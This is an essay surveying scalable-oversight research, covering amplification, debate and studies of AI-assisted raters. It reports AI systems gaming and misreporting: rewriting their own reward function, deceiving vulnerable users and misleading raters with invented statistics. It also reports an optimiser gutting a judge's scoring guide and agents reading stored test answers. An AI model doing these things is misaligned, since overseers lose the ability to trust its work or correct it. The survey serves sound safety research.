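Nobody appears to have tried Uesato and colleagues' algorithm on a language model, but later experiments show that such models can learn to tamper. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward function, although nobody had trained them to. Retraining the models did not eliminate the behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the models did this less than 1% of the time, and that such a series of tasks may not arise naturally.

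If the agent can tamper only by editing a file, developers can deny it permission. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) makes this point about the tests that score a model's code. Permissions don't help when the agent influences the person giving the ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

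A manipulative reply is much closer to a self-aggrandizing action than to a fixed bonus, because it raises its own rating. Decoupling may offer little protection, because the overseer has to read a reply to rate it. A reply persuasive enough to mislead him can do so whether the assistant sends it or only asks about it.

Developers also often train models on comparisons between the models' own answers. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how a model can influence these comparisons so that the reward model learns to score biased answers higher, and further training amplifies the bias. The paper's proposed test for this looks for two distinct groups of answers, with the biased group scoring higher, but it has a false positive rate of 56%.

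Africa and Ting (2025) tested a simpler kind of decoupling in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They had two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, complete a task and then grade their own answers. In one version, the model's grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an external score.

The difference was greatest on one-sentence summaries of news articles. When the grade was the reward, the models graded themselves about 0.92 above their true scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. When training ignored the grade, the gap was about 0.55. On arithmetic and on judging whether film reviews were positive, where the right answer is clear, the models hardly overrated themselves when training ignored their grades. Ignoring the grade therefore removed the incentive to inflate it, but didn't make the models good judges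 of their own summaries.

The experiment covered only three tasks and 500 rounds of training. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

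## Building an overseer from a person and AI assistants

Suppose an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. Christiano described this case to Robert Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. The overseer can approve the design and see whether it works, but then he is back to judging by results. Rejecting it because he doesn't understand it means permanently giving up a large range of things the AI could do for him.

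MONA and decoupled approval don't help with this choice, because both rely on an overseer who can already give a sensible rating. Christiano wants to make the overseer better at judging. He told Wiblin that many existing methods implicitly rely on a person who can understand what the AI is doing, and that training a safe AI seems easier when the overseer is smarter than the AI. He therefore divides the problem into finding a way to train an AI under a smarter overseer and producing that overseer.

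### Arthur helps Hugh to rate Arthur

Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* starts from the idea that a weak agent that thinks for long enough can oversee a slightly smarter one. The smarter agent can then oversee one that is slightly smarter again, and so on until technology, rather than the overseer, limits how smart the agents can be.

The designers define an action's rating as whatever Hugh would say if someone asked him, "How do you rate this action?" Before answering, Hugh can consult Arthur. For the accelerator, he might ask whether the magnets could produce the field the design requires, or which step of the argument is weakest. Arthur's reply is also an action, so Arthur chooses it by predicting how Hugh would rate it, and Hugh can consult Arthur again when rating it. This recursion has no end, but the definition is complete before Arthur does anything.

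Nobody has to carry out the whole regress, because Arthur answers most questions from what he has already learned and the real Hugh rates only a random sample of his actions. Suppose Hugh consults Arthur ten times for each rating and rates 1% of Arthur's replies. Each rating then leads to 0.1 more ratings on average, and those lead to 0.01 more, so the total is about 1.11 ratings, including the first. If Hugh rated 10% of the replies, each rating would lead to another one on average, and the expected amount of work would have no limit.

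At first, Arthur is little help as an assistant, so Hugh rates actions mostly alone. As Arthur learns from those ratings, he begins to answer simple questions reliably, which helps Hugh catch faults he would have missed before. Training on the better ratings improves Arthur, who then helps Hugh with the next ones.

Each gain can be very small. Christiano asked Wiblin to imagine an AI that thinks for two seconds before each decision, overseen by 20 copies that also think for two seconds each. The copies are "one gradient step behind", meaning they lack only the latest small adjustment from training. He hopes that 20 slightly weaker agents that divide up the work can judge a decision better than one slightly stronger agent can make it. Towards the end of training, copies of the AI would do nearly all the overseeing, with little contribution from the person.

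If this works, the ability bound matters much less. Christiano has pointed out that approval doesn't hold back an agent that is weaker than its overseer, because the agent can rely on the overseer's view of the long-term consequences. Maximising approval might be acceptable when Hugh has a capable team, even if it would limit the agent too much when he works alone.

### A scheme that someone could program

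Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns the idea into a procedure with two learning algorithms, A and B. A proposes actions, and B looks for proposals worth challenging.

1. A proposes an action. With 99% probability, the system simply takes it.
2. In the remaining 1% of cases, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B lets it pass, the system takes the action and B scores 0.
3. If B challenges, the system notifies Hugh. He starts as many assistants as he likes, each of which works by this same procedure, and uses them to find and weigh possible faults in the proposal.
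4. Hugh gives A a score of 1 or −1 for the proposal, and gives B a score of 1 or −1 for the decision to challenge it.
5. The system discards the proposal and asks A for a new one.

Hugh's assistants are more conservative than the main agent. They never take an action immediately, so B can challenge everything they do. If one of them tells Hugh that the accelerator's cooling system is adequate, B can dispute the claim, and Hugh can start more assistants to settle the matter.

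The scores give B a reason to be selective. If B thinks a challenge has a probability p of being justified, it expects to score p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is more than a half. A learns only from the actions that B challenges, so if B overlooks some kind of fault, A can keep committing it. The number of disputes also depends on how often B challenges. If Hugh needs ten replies from assistants to settle a challenge, and B challenges one reply in twenty, each dispute leads to about half of another on average, for a total of about two, including the first. If B challenged more than about one in ten, the disputes would multiply faster than Hugh could settle them.

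Christiano emphasised that somebody could already write this code, which was unusual among proposals meant to keep working as AI improves. The hard part was building A and B well enough. By his test of success, an approval-directed agent should be able to do any task that an AI could do for its own ends, nearly as efficiently and without side effects that the operator would dislike. For example, if an AI could design a rocket because rockets would help it make paperclips, an approval-directed agent should be able to design one too.

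Christiano's scheme depended on three hopes. One, which he called "explicability", was that AI systems would be nearly as good at explaining why they want to do something as they are at choosing what to do, even if the explanation takes longer. He admitted that this would be hard to achieve. It seems much easier to train a drone by how well it flies than to train it to explain why a particular rotor movement suits the situation.

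Christiano also hoped for "efficacy", which means that with the agents' help Hugh can evaluate their proposals as if he were as smart as they are. This requires the team to learn to evaluate explanations without an outside source telling it whether it got them right, since all the direction has to come from Hugh. It isn't enough for Hugh to do whatever an AI tells him, although that would trivially make the two together as smart as the AI.

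The remaining hope, "soundness", is that A can't learn to win approval by undermining the evaluation. Arbital distinguishes attacks the team can recover from, such as a lie that B or another assistant could rebut, from those it can't, such as threatening Hugh or breaking into the computer that records his scores. Practice helps the team find and fix weaknesses to recoverable attacks, but it doesn't help where even a few failures would be unacceptable.

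An earlier version tried to improve soundness with "watchdogs", slightly less intelligent algorithms that would filter anything from A or B before Hugh read it. Christiano dropped the watchdogs because A and B might find ways to communicate with them, so their limited intelligence guaranteed nothing. He said this might be a bad omen of surprises to come. The same worry applies to B, which is supposed to expose A's faults but may come to share them.

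### ALBA and iterated amplification

By 2016 Christiano was writing code for a fuller version, which he called ALBA. It alternates between two operations. In amplification, a person works on a problem with many copies of the current agent. The team is slow, but it should be more capable than any of its members. Training then produces a single fast agent that does roughly what the team would do, and this agent becomes the assistant in the next round:

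Aₙ₊₁ = Train(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

Here H is the person and Aₙ is the agent after n rounds. To evaluate the accelerator, Hugh might ask one copy about the magnets, another about the cost and a third about safety. In a later round, once an assistant has learned to answer the safety question without dividing it up, Hugh can ask something harder. ALBA also includes a step that makes the team more reliable before each round of amplification.

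The game-playing program AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way. It searched through possible continuations to find better moves than its neural network suggested on its own, then trained the network to choose those moves without the search. The stronger network made the next search stronger. In Go, the final score shows whether the program is improving, but ALBA has to rely on the team's judgment.

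The agent can be trained by imitation, learning to produce what the team would produce. In approval-based amplification, which Christiano preferred, the agent proposes its own actions and learns from the team's ratings. Hugh's team then only has to judge the agent's design for an accelerator rather than come up with one itself.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presented a general form of the method, called Iterated Amplification. It is meant for tasks too complicated for a person to demonstrate or judge directly, and it builds a training signal for difficult problems by combining solutions to easier ones. In an OpenAI blog post, Christiano and Amodei described their exploration of it as preliminary and expected later versions to include feedback from actual people.

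They also compared it to debate, a proposal from the same group at OpenAI. One AI recommends an action, a second explains what is wrong with it, and the two answer each other until a person decides who is right. The debate follows only one line of argument, but the critic chooses which one, so a strong critic's failure to win suggests that the other lines would have failed too. Christiano told Wiblin that debate and amplification very likely both work or both fail. He was unsure whether debates favour accurate answers or just answers that are easy to defend. He found it "incredibly intimidating" to imagine a smart person who knows no calculus judging a dispute between two quantum physicists about an accelerator experiment.

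### How errors add up

An overseer assembled from many small judgments can go wrong in many places. Suppose Hugh asks ten questions, each assistant asks ten more before replying, and each of those asks another ten. That makes 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 consultations. If each has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that none does is

0.99¹¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.000014

or about 1 in 70,000. If any single error could spoil Hugh's verdict, the team would be almost useless, although each member is right 99% of the time.

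The natural remedy is to put each question to three assistants and accept the majority's answer. That answer is wrong only if at least two assistants are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The chance that all 1,110 answers are right rises to about 72%, but the process requires three times as many consultations.

This assumes that the three assistants err independently, but they may be copies of one model. If a question that misleads one copy misleads them all, voting doesn't help, and the chance of a clean result is still 1 in 70,000. Suppose instead that each copy errs 1% of the time, but only a tenth of those errors come from questions that mislead all three. The chance is then about 25%, compared with 72% if the errors were independent.

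*Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a set of informal notes, describes MAKER, a system in which language models completed more than a million steps without an error by voting across independent samples. A program could check the answer to each step exactly. According to the notes, less reliable checks can also work if they accept correct answers more often than incorrect ones and don't all fail together. The notes identify the second condition as the harder one to meet when language models do the checking.

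Christiano was less concerned about ordinary mistakes than about an assistant that stops trying to help. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagined many copies of himself working together, each with an irresistible urge "to watch the world burn" on one day in a million. Even in a large group, two copies are very unlikely to have the urge on the same day, so the others should be able to restrain the one that does. He thought that a group might reduce the risk to one day in a billion. But some situations might affect every copy at once, much as a well-chosen argument could mislead everyone who read it. Christiano treated these as a separate problem because adding more copies doesn't help.

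For the problem of rare, independent failures, he proposed that three agents discuss a decision, each suggest an action, and then vote for all the suggestions they approve of. The system picks at random among those with the most votes. He pointed out several ways in which this is harder than checking a sum three times:

- Good agents may give different answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and agents can't recognise each other's good answers, a vote can't reduce the 1% chance of picking the bad one.
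- Plans extend over many steps. If the group adopts one agent's opening move, the others may not understand the plan well enough to take over when that agent fails. They need to develop a shared plan first.
- The agents must have similar abilities. A much smarter bad agent could influence which suggestion wins, or slip in a fault too subtle for the others to notice.
- Discussion takes up time that the agents could have spent on the problem itself.

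Making a team more reliable therefore makes it somewhat less capable, and vice versa. The scheme needs to combine both kinds of change so that the team ends up more reliable and more capable overall. Christiano thought this was quite plausible but far from certain.

An agent trained on approval has some protection against the team's rare errors that an imitator lacks. If the team misjudges an action 1% of the time, the action's average rating changes by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that maximises its average rating should still avoid anything the team usually rates very low, whereas an imitator might copy the 1% of bad behaviour. The protection disappears if the team's errors aren't rare, as in the example with 1,110 consultations, or if the agent can predict which of its actions the team will misjudge.

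### Whether judgment survives being divided

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that most hard problems can be divided in this way. He accepts that some can, as when a production line divides up the work of making a car or a competitive market divides production among firms. But a method for aligning AI can't depend on problems being easy to divide. Hugh's team has to divide each question, then each of the smaller questions, and a single part that can't be divided can make the whole attempt fail.

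Wentworth asks whether a group of a hundred can do in a month what one person can when nobody does more than a small piece of the work. Without that limit, the group could always succeed by letting one member do everything. He also expects a team of assistants to have the problems of human institutions, because the assistants imitate people. One commenter had asked why those problems should carry over to something so different from a company or a government. Another thought that people could trade real-world examples for and against dividing up work forever.

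Approval-based amplification requires less of the team than Wentworth assumes, because the team only has to evaluate a proposal rather than design it. A good explanation from the agent can also help the team see which parts to check. But somebody on the team may still need to understand the whole theory at once to judge the accelerator, and in that case dividing up the evaluation is no easier than dividing up the design.

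Yudkowsky's objection is about motives. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a person who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and the room gives sensible answers in Chinese. If the conversation is about food, the person can't order the dish he likes, because he doesn't know what the conversation is about. Christiano once described to Yudkowsky a system of people who each worked for one day and passed messages to one another, where nobody saw the whole picture. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and argued that if no member understands what the system is doing, it doesn't matter that all of them are decent people.

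Christiano replied that he doesn't assume a system made of aligned parts is aligned. He thinks an AI acquires harmful aims because something in the system optimises for them. He wants to begin with weak agents that don't do this, combine them without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still introduce it by accident. For instance, if Hugh's assistants mechanically searched millions of reports for the one most likely to satisfy him, they would find a persuasive report even if none of them wanted to deceive him. Christiano's reply therefore depends on the assistants recognising a dangerous method when they are about to use it, which is hard if each sees only a fragment of the task.

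### Whether early flaws are passed on

Amplification works by induction. If each team is trustworthy and smarter than the next agent, it can train that agent to be trustworthy too, and the agent can join the next team. Christiano told Wiblin that many people who consider the method hopeless reject this step. They think anyone who knew how to organise 20 AIs into a team that was trustworthy and smarter than its members would already have solved the alignment problem, and wouldn't need the rest of the scheme.

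Training the first assistant may also be risky. In one forum discussion, a participant defended amplification by arguing that it never makes a sudden jump, since the smartest trustworthy system available is always close in ability to the one in training. Shlegeris guessed Yudkowsky would answer that even a dim assistant might require a very powerful learning algorithm, which could produce an agent with dangerous aims of its own before the first round was over.

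Suppose the flaw is milder, and early versions of Arthur never think about what an accelerator does to the groundwater. When they help Hugh evaluate a design, they don't mention it. The next Arthur learns from ratings that ignore groundwater, and then advises Hugh. Christiano expects a corrigible team to correct small errors in its own values, but it has to notice them first. Hugh might think of groundwater himself in an early round, but he is less likely to near the end, when he does little of the judging.

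Yudkowsky saw exact imitation of people as one possible way to stop flaws from building up, since a perfect copy of a decent person would be just as decent. But he thought an AI able to produce such a copy would already have to be extremely powerful, and that a less exact copy might quickly lose that guarantee of decency. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't realistic. He relies instead on informed oversight, in which the overseer knows whatever the agent knows about an action's faults, and on checks for situations where a new agent would behave badly. He said that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

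### Whether the supervisors keep pace

Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, pressed Christiano on a different weakness in a written exchange in December 2022, *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*. They discussed a planning AI, which proposes actions, and a supervisor AI, which helps people evaluate them. Alfour supposed that people and the supervisor could judge plans up to a day long, and that the planner learned to avoid bad ones. If the planner then learned to plan years ahead, it might propose a bad long-term plan that the supervisor approved.

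Christiano asked how the planner had learned to look years ahead without practising on plans of that length. He expected the supervisor to benefit from the same method, whatever it was. Alfour suggested that the planner might search the internet for better ways to learn, try ten of them and find one that worked. Christiano replied that the supervisor could use that technique too.

In his version, the planner and the supervisor are parts of a single model, learning from the same data and sharing most of their internal machinery. The planner earns reward when people, with the supervisor's help, expect its plans to have good consequences. The supervisor earns reward for accurately answering questions such as how turning on a machine will affect a room's temperature. If the planner proposes using a calculator, the supervisor can help people give the action a lower rating because it is risky.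 If the planner goes ahead, both learn from the result. The supervisor doesn't have to foresee everything, as long as its answers are at least as accurate as the planner's implicit beliefs.

This is a good answer to the idea that one half of the model will suddenly outgrow the other, but it doesn't ensure that the supervisor reports what the planner knows. Christiano said his research focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands something about a plan's consequences but the supervisor doesn't use that understanding in its answers.

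Alfour also worried that the planner might take notes, run programs and build tools until it was only one part of a larger system, and that this system might pursue aims that neither the planner nor the supervisor had represented. Both agreed this was possible in principle, even if the only tool was something like pencil and paper. Christiano thought it mostly moved the problem to a different step. If the planner built a successor, the team would judge that decision too, including its effect on safety, so Alfour still had to explain why the judgment would fail. Alfour answered that consequences get harder to see as a system grows more complex. Christiano agreed that the usual technical methods, such as training on human feedback, don't help much with the risks Alfour described.

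### How capable the method can become

Yudkowsky also doubts that a team of limited agents can reach the level of understanding that Christiano needs. He asked Christiano to imagine copies of an agent that each run for one day, starting with a knowledge of arithmetic and able to learn algebra by evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus and that no everyday comparison explains well enough to use. He could imagine them doing it only as cogs in a machine they didn't understand. He wasn't sure that people of below-average intelligence who lived for a single day would ever invent even the wheel. If such a team trained a system much smarter than its members to win their approval, he expected the smarter system to manipulate them.

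He used Go to make a related point. Suppose a neural network finds better moves when it thinks for longer, but stops improving after a while. Designers could train a second network to reach the same conclusions faster, then let that one think for longer. This wouldn't take them past the point where the first network stopped improving, because nothing outside the network shows whether its play is getting better. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he thinks that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

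Byrnes has the same doubt about the nanotechnology plan in his 2026 post. Hugh could ask assistants to explain the plan to him, but somebody has to form the concepts first, and Byrnes doesn't believe that a team built up from the overseer's own judgments would form them. Amplification overcomes this objection only if answering a long series of small questions can produce new concepts as well as apply old ones.

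Other critics think Christiano is asking for more than is needed. He told Wiblin that some would be satisfied with an AI that could safely take one action that greatly reduced the danger from other AI systems. A person might be able to understand such an action, in which case an ordinary overseer could judge it. Christiano wants a method that keeps working at any level of ability because he expects competition to push developers towards whatever performs best.

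Competition also limits how slow the method can be. Christiano told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom it. If the three assistants had to run for every action, they would account for a good part of such a slowdown, but the agent acts alone most of the time, and the team reviews only a sample of its actions.

Yudkowsky thought much depended on whether developers could train imperfect imitations of people, trust them and combine them without already having an aligned superintelligence. Christiano thought the two disagreed about how far difficult thinking can be divided into easier pieces, and he wanted to settle that by experiment. Developing new algorithms was far beyond the AI systems of the time, so he asked for simpler tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results.

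## Measuring whether assisted overseers judge better

Amplification relies on a person judging better with AI assistants than without them. Researchers can test this on questions that have known answers but that the person can't settle alone, such as whether a long program contains a bug. They compare the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

An overseer working with an AI assistant has to judge more accurately than either does alone. Suppose Hugh, the overseer, judges 70 of 100 programs correctly alone, the AI judges 85 correctly, and Hugh judges 80 correctly with the AI's help. The help has improved his judgment, but the developers would get more accurate ratings by leaving him out. They would then be relying entirely on one AI to judge another AI's work.

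Approval can also rise without any improvement in accuracy. Suppose half of an agent's programs are correct, and training raises the number Hugh approves from 60 in 100 to 70. If still only half are correct, at least 20 of the approved programs must be wrong, up from at least 10. The agent has learned to make its programs look correct, and developers who track only its approval ratings will mistake this for progress.

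### Early critiques and debates

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques and, on most tasks, were better at criticising their own work, even though that work was harder to fault.

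Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI, described LLM critics trained to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critics' reviews to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Teams of people and critics reported fewer of these because the people threw out false alarms, but the teams caught only about as many real bugs as the critics did alone.

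Other researchers tested debate between two AI systems, usually comparing it with consultancy, where the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about a long text that they couldn't read in full. In 2023, longer debates did better than consultancy when only the debaters could read the text. A 2024 study found that when debaters had no such hidden information, debate did not consistently do better than having the judge answer the question directly.

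Consultancy was also a weak baseline for debate. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the researchers made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because an adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A real assistant should be right more than half the time, so these trials provide little evidence about whether debate beats an ordinary helpful assistant.

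### Raters misled by a trained model

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied unaided raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on automatic imitations of human ratings, then asked people to judge answers the models gave before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long story, and could read the story and the model's argument. Ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

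Training barely improved the answers, but people approved of them more often. They also approved of many more wrong ones:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
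| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models backed wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote.

These figures need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the models had little chance of learning to answer the story questions correctly. The training software had cut the stories so short that, by another model's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never received the stories. The problem was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were cut off.

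Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups and used a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They report that Wen's team defended the limited information as part of a realistic design, though the team's paper hadn't mentioned this limit. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two set-ups, and they still consider the general danger plausible.

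The original study is still good evidence that people with just a few minutes can be misled by a model that has learned only to be convincing, but it is poor evidence about how often ordinary training produces such a model. However, an overseer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would recreate the study's faulty set-up, because the agent would get no extra reward for being right.

### Fact-checking with an assistant

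The most encouraging result comes from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The researchers recruited these raters from an online pool they hadn't screened for fact-checking skill. An AI rater that could search the web also checked each sentence 50 times. The researchers took its majority verdict and used the share of runs that agreed to measure its confidence.

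The AI was right 87.7% of the time, while the majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human vote. Jain and colleagues used the human verdict for these sentences and the AI's for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Different groups of raters then saw different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Only a list of search results with word-for-word quotations from web pages clearly improved accuracy. When the AI's own verdict was right, this list raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, although they never saw the verdict. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than raters without help.

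Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict answered correctly about 86% of the time when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Warning raters that the AI could be mistaken didn't prevent the losses. In another condition, raters saw two opposing cases side by side, as in a one-round debate. They didn't defer to wrong verdicts, but they didn't benefit from right ones either, and may have ignored both cases.

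When human raters were given quotations, the combined system reached 91.3%, better than the people alone, the AI alone or the combination without quotations. Practice may explain part of this gain, because some of those raters had taken part in earlier rounds, while the results they were compared with came from the first round. In a later round with more practised raters, the combination reached 90.3% without help, and quotations no longer made a difference. Showing these raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

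### A wider test

Jain also worked on a broader study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which went less well. It collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, dishonest answers from AI systems, and plans by AI agents that might be unsafe. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict.

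The human verdict was right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%, but they were often wrong on different items. The human verdict was right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, so someone who always knew which to trust would have scored 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

The researchers tried two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet gave the rater up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the second, Gemini divided the question into parts, answered those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater. The second kind resembles how an amplified team would divide its work.

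| Accuracy of the human verdict | Possible answers from Sonnet | Divided questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All items, without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All items, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items the AI got wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Items the AI got wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |

Help barely changed the raters' overall accuracy, but raters with help corrected about two-fifths fewer of the AI's errors. On the items the AI got right, help raised accuracy by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 points with Gemini, so it mostly brought the raters' judgments closer to their assistants'.

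A list of alternatives didn't prevent this. In one dataset of honest and dishonest AI answers, Sonnet's top-ranked answer was sometimes wrong while another on its list was right. In those cases, only 11% of the responses that chose an answer from the list chose the right one. Sonnet's ranking was hidden, so the raters weren't deferring to it. Perhaps the wrong answer came with a better reason, or the raters found the same mistake tempting.

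The divided questions were a weak test of dividing work between the raters and the AI. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself, so the raters mostly reviewed its answers. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias, but Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions. Neither assistant could search the web. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of groups doesn't establish that the help caused the differences. They also didn't test quotations alone, the kind of help that had worked for Jain.

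They had little success choosing between human and AI verdicts either. Across 260 combinations of datasets and methods, even the best policy for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than relying on the better single source. The AI's confidence was also a weaker guide to its accuracy than in the fact-checking study, where it had been a good one. Given one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, choosing the one with higher stated confidence would be correct about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

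### Debate before people with false beliefs

Carro and colleagues ran a trial with 507 non-expert judges. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known topics in technology, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Each copy wrote three short arguments. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, and every judge chose between the statements both before and after the intervention.

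Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was less than eight points above a coin toss. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing.

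In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, picked the right statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate. The comparison is rough, but by the three-way test, debate helped people judge better, though they were still much less accurate than an AI working alone. The questions were about published facts, which a model could have learned in training. An overseer also has to judge new proposals, and nobody can assume that the AI's answers about those are honest.

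### The persuasive assistant

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI systems can change people's minds. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and were paid to prepare, but the AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

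The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

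Listeners were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were linked as closely as accurate ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

So an overseer like Hugh can't treat feeling well informed by his assistant as evidence that he is. A fluent assistant can sway him towards its conclusion whether or not it is right, which is consistent with the results for raters who had help. Shorter, slower advice would reduce this effect but wouldn't be more accurate. Quotations may be safer because the assistant can select but not alter them, though Wen's models also misled people with selective quotations.

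The experiments measured opinions and donations, not accuracy on questions with known answers, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade. An assistant instructed to help might behave differently. But if its training rewards it for Hugh's approval, it has an incentive to learn persuasion without being told. The effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. This fading would do little to protect the training process, which would use the rating Hugh gave on the day.

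### AI judges in place of people

AI judges already do much of the rating, and they can be more accurate than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims with 70.1% accuracy after a debate. AI judges that imitated people with such backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

Assistance improves AI judges' accuracy no more reliably than it does people's. In Carro's trial, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

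Using tests on code and logic problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for why debate helps only in some cases. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked much less on its own once it had a critique, which closely resembles human over-reliance. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit of a full debate at a lower cost.

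An agent in training puts far more pressure on a judge than these tests do. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI ratings. They also cite another 2026 study in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

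Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes failures in systems he ran. One program repeatedly rewrote an AI judge's instructions to bring its scores for software closer to expert scores. It eventually replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving scores, so everything received a default 3 out of 5. These defaults happened to be closer to the expert scores on average, with an error of 0.92 instead of 0.96, so the system kept the broken judge. In another case, agents passed every test by reading stored answers, although their true pass rate was 68%.

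Wahi's remedy is to let mechanical checks overrule the AI judge but never the reverse. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* has a similar rule, under which an answer must pass checks that each have a limited chance of passing a false claim. Both rules need something a machine can check. Wahi's evidence is also thin, since his test sets contained only 9 to 100 cases and a model produced most of the expert scores for software.

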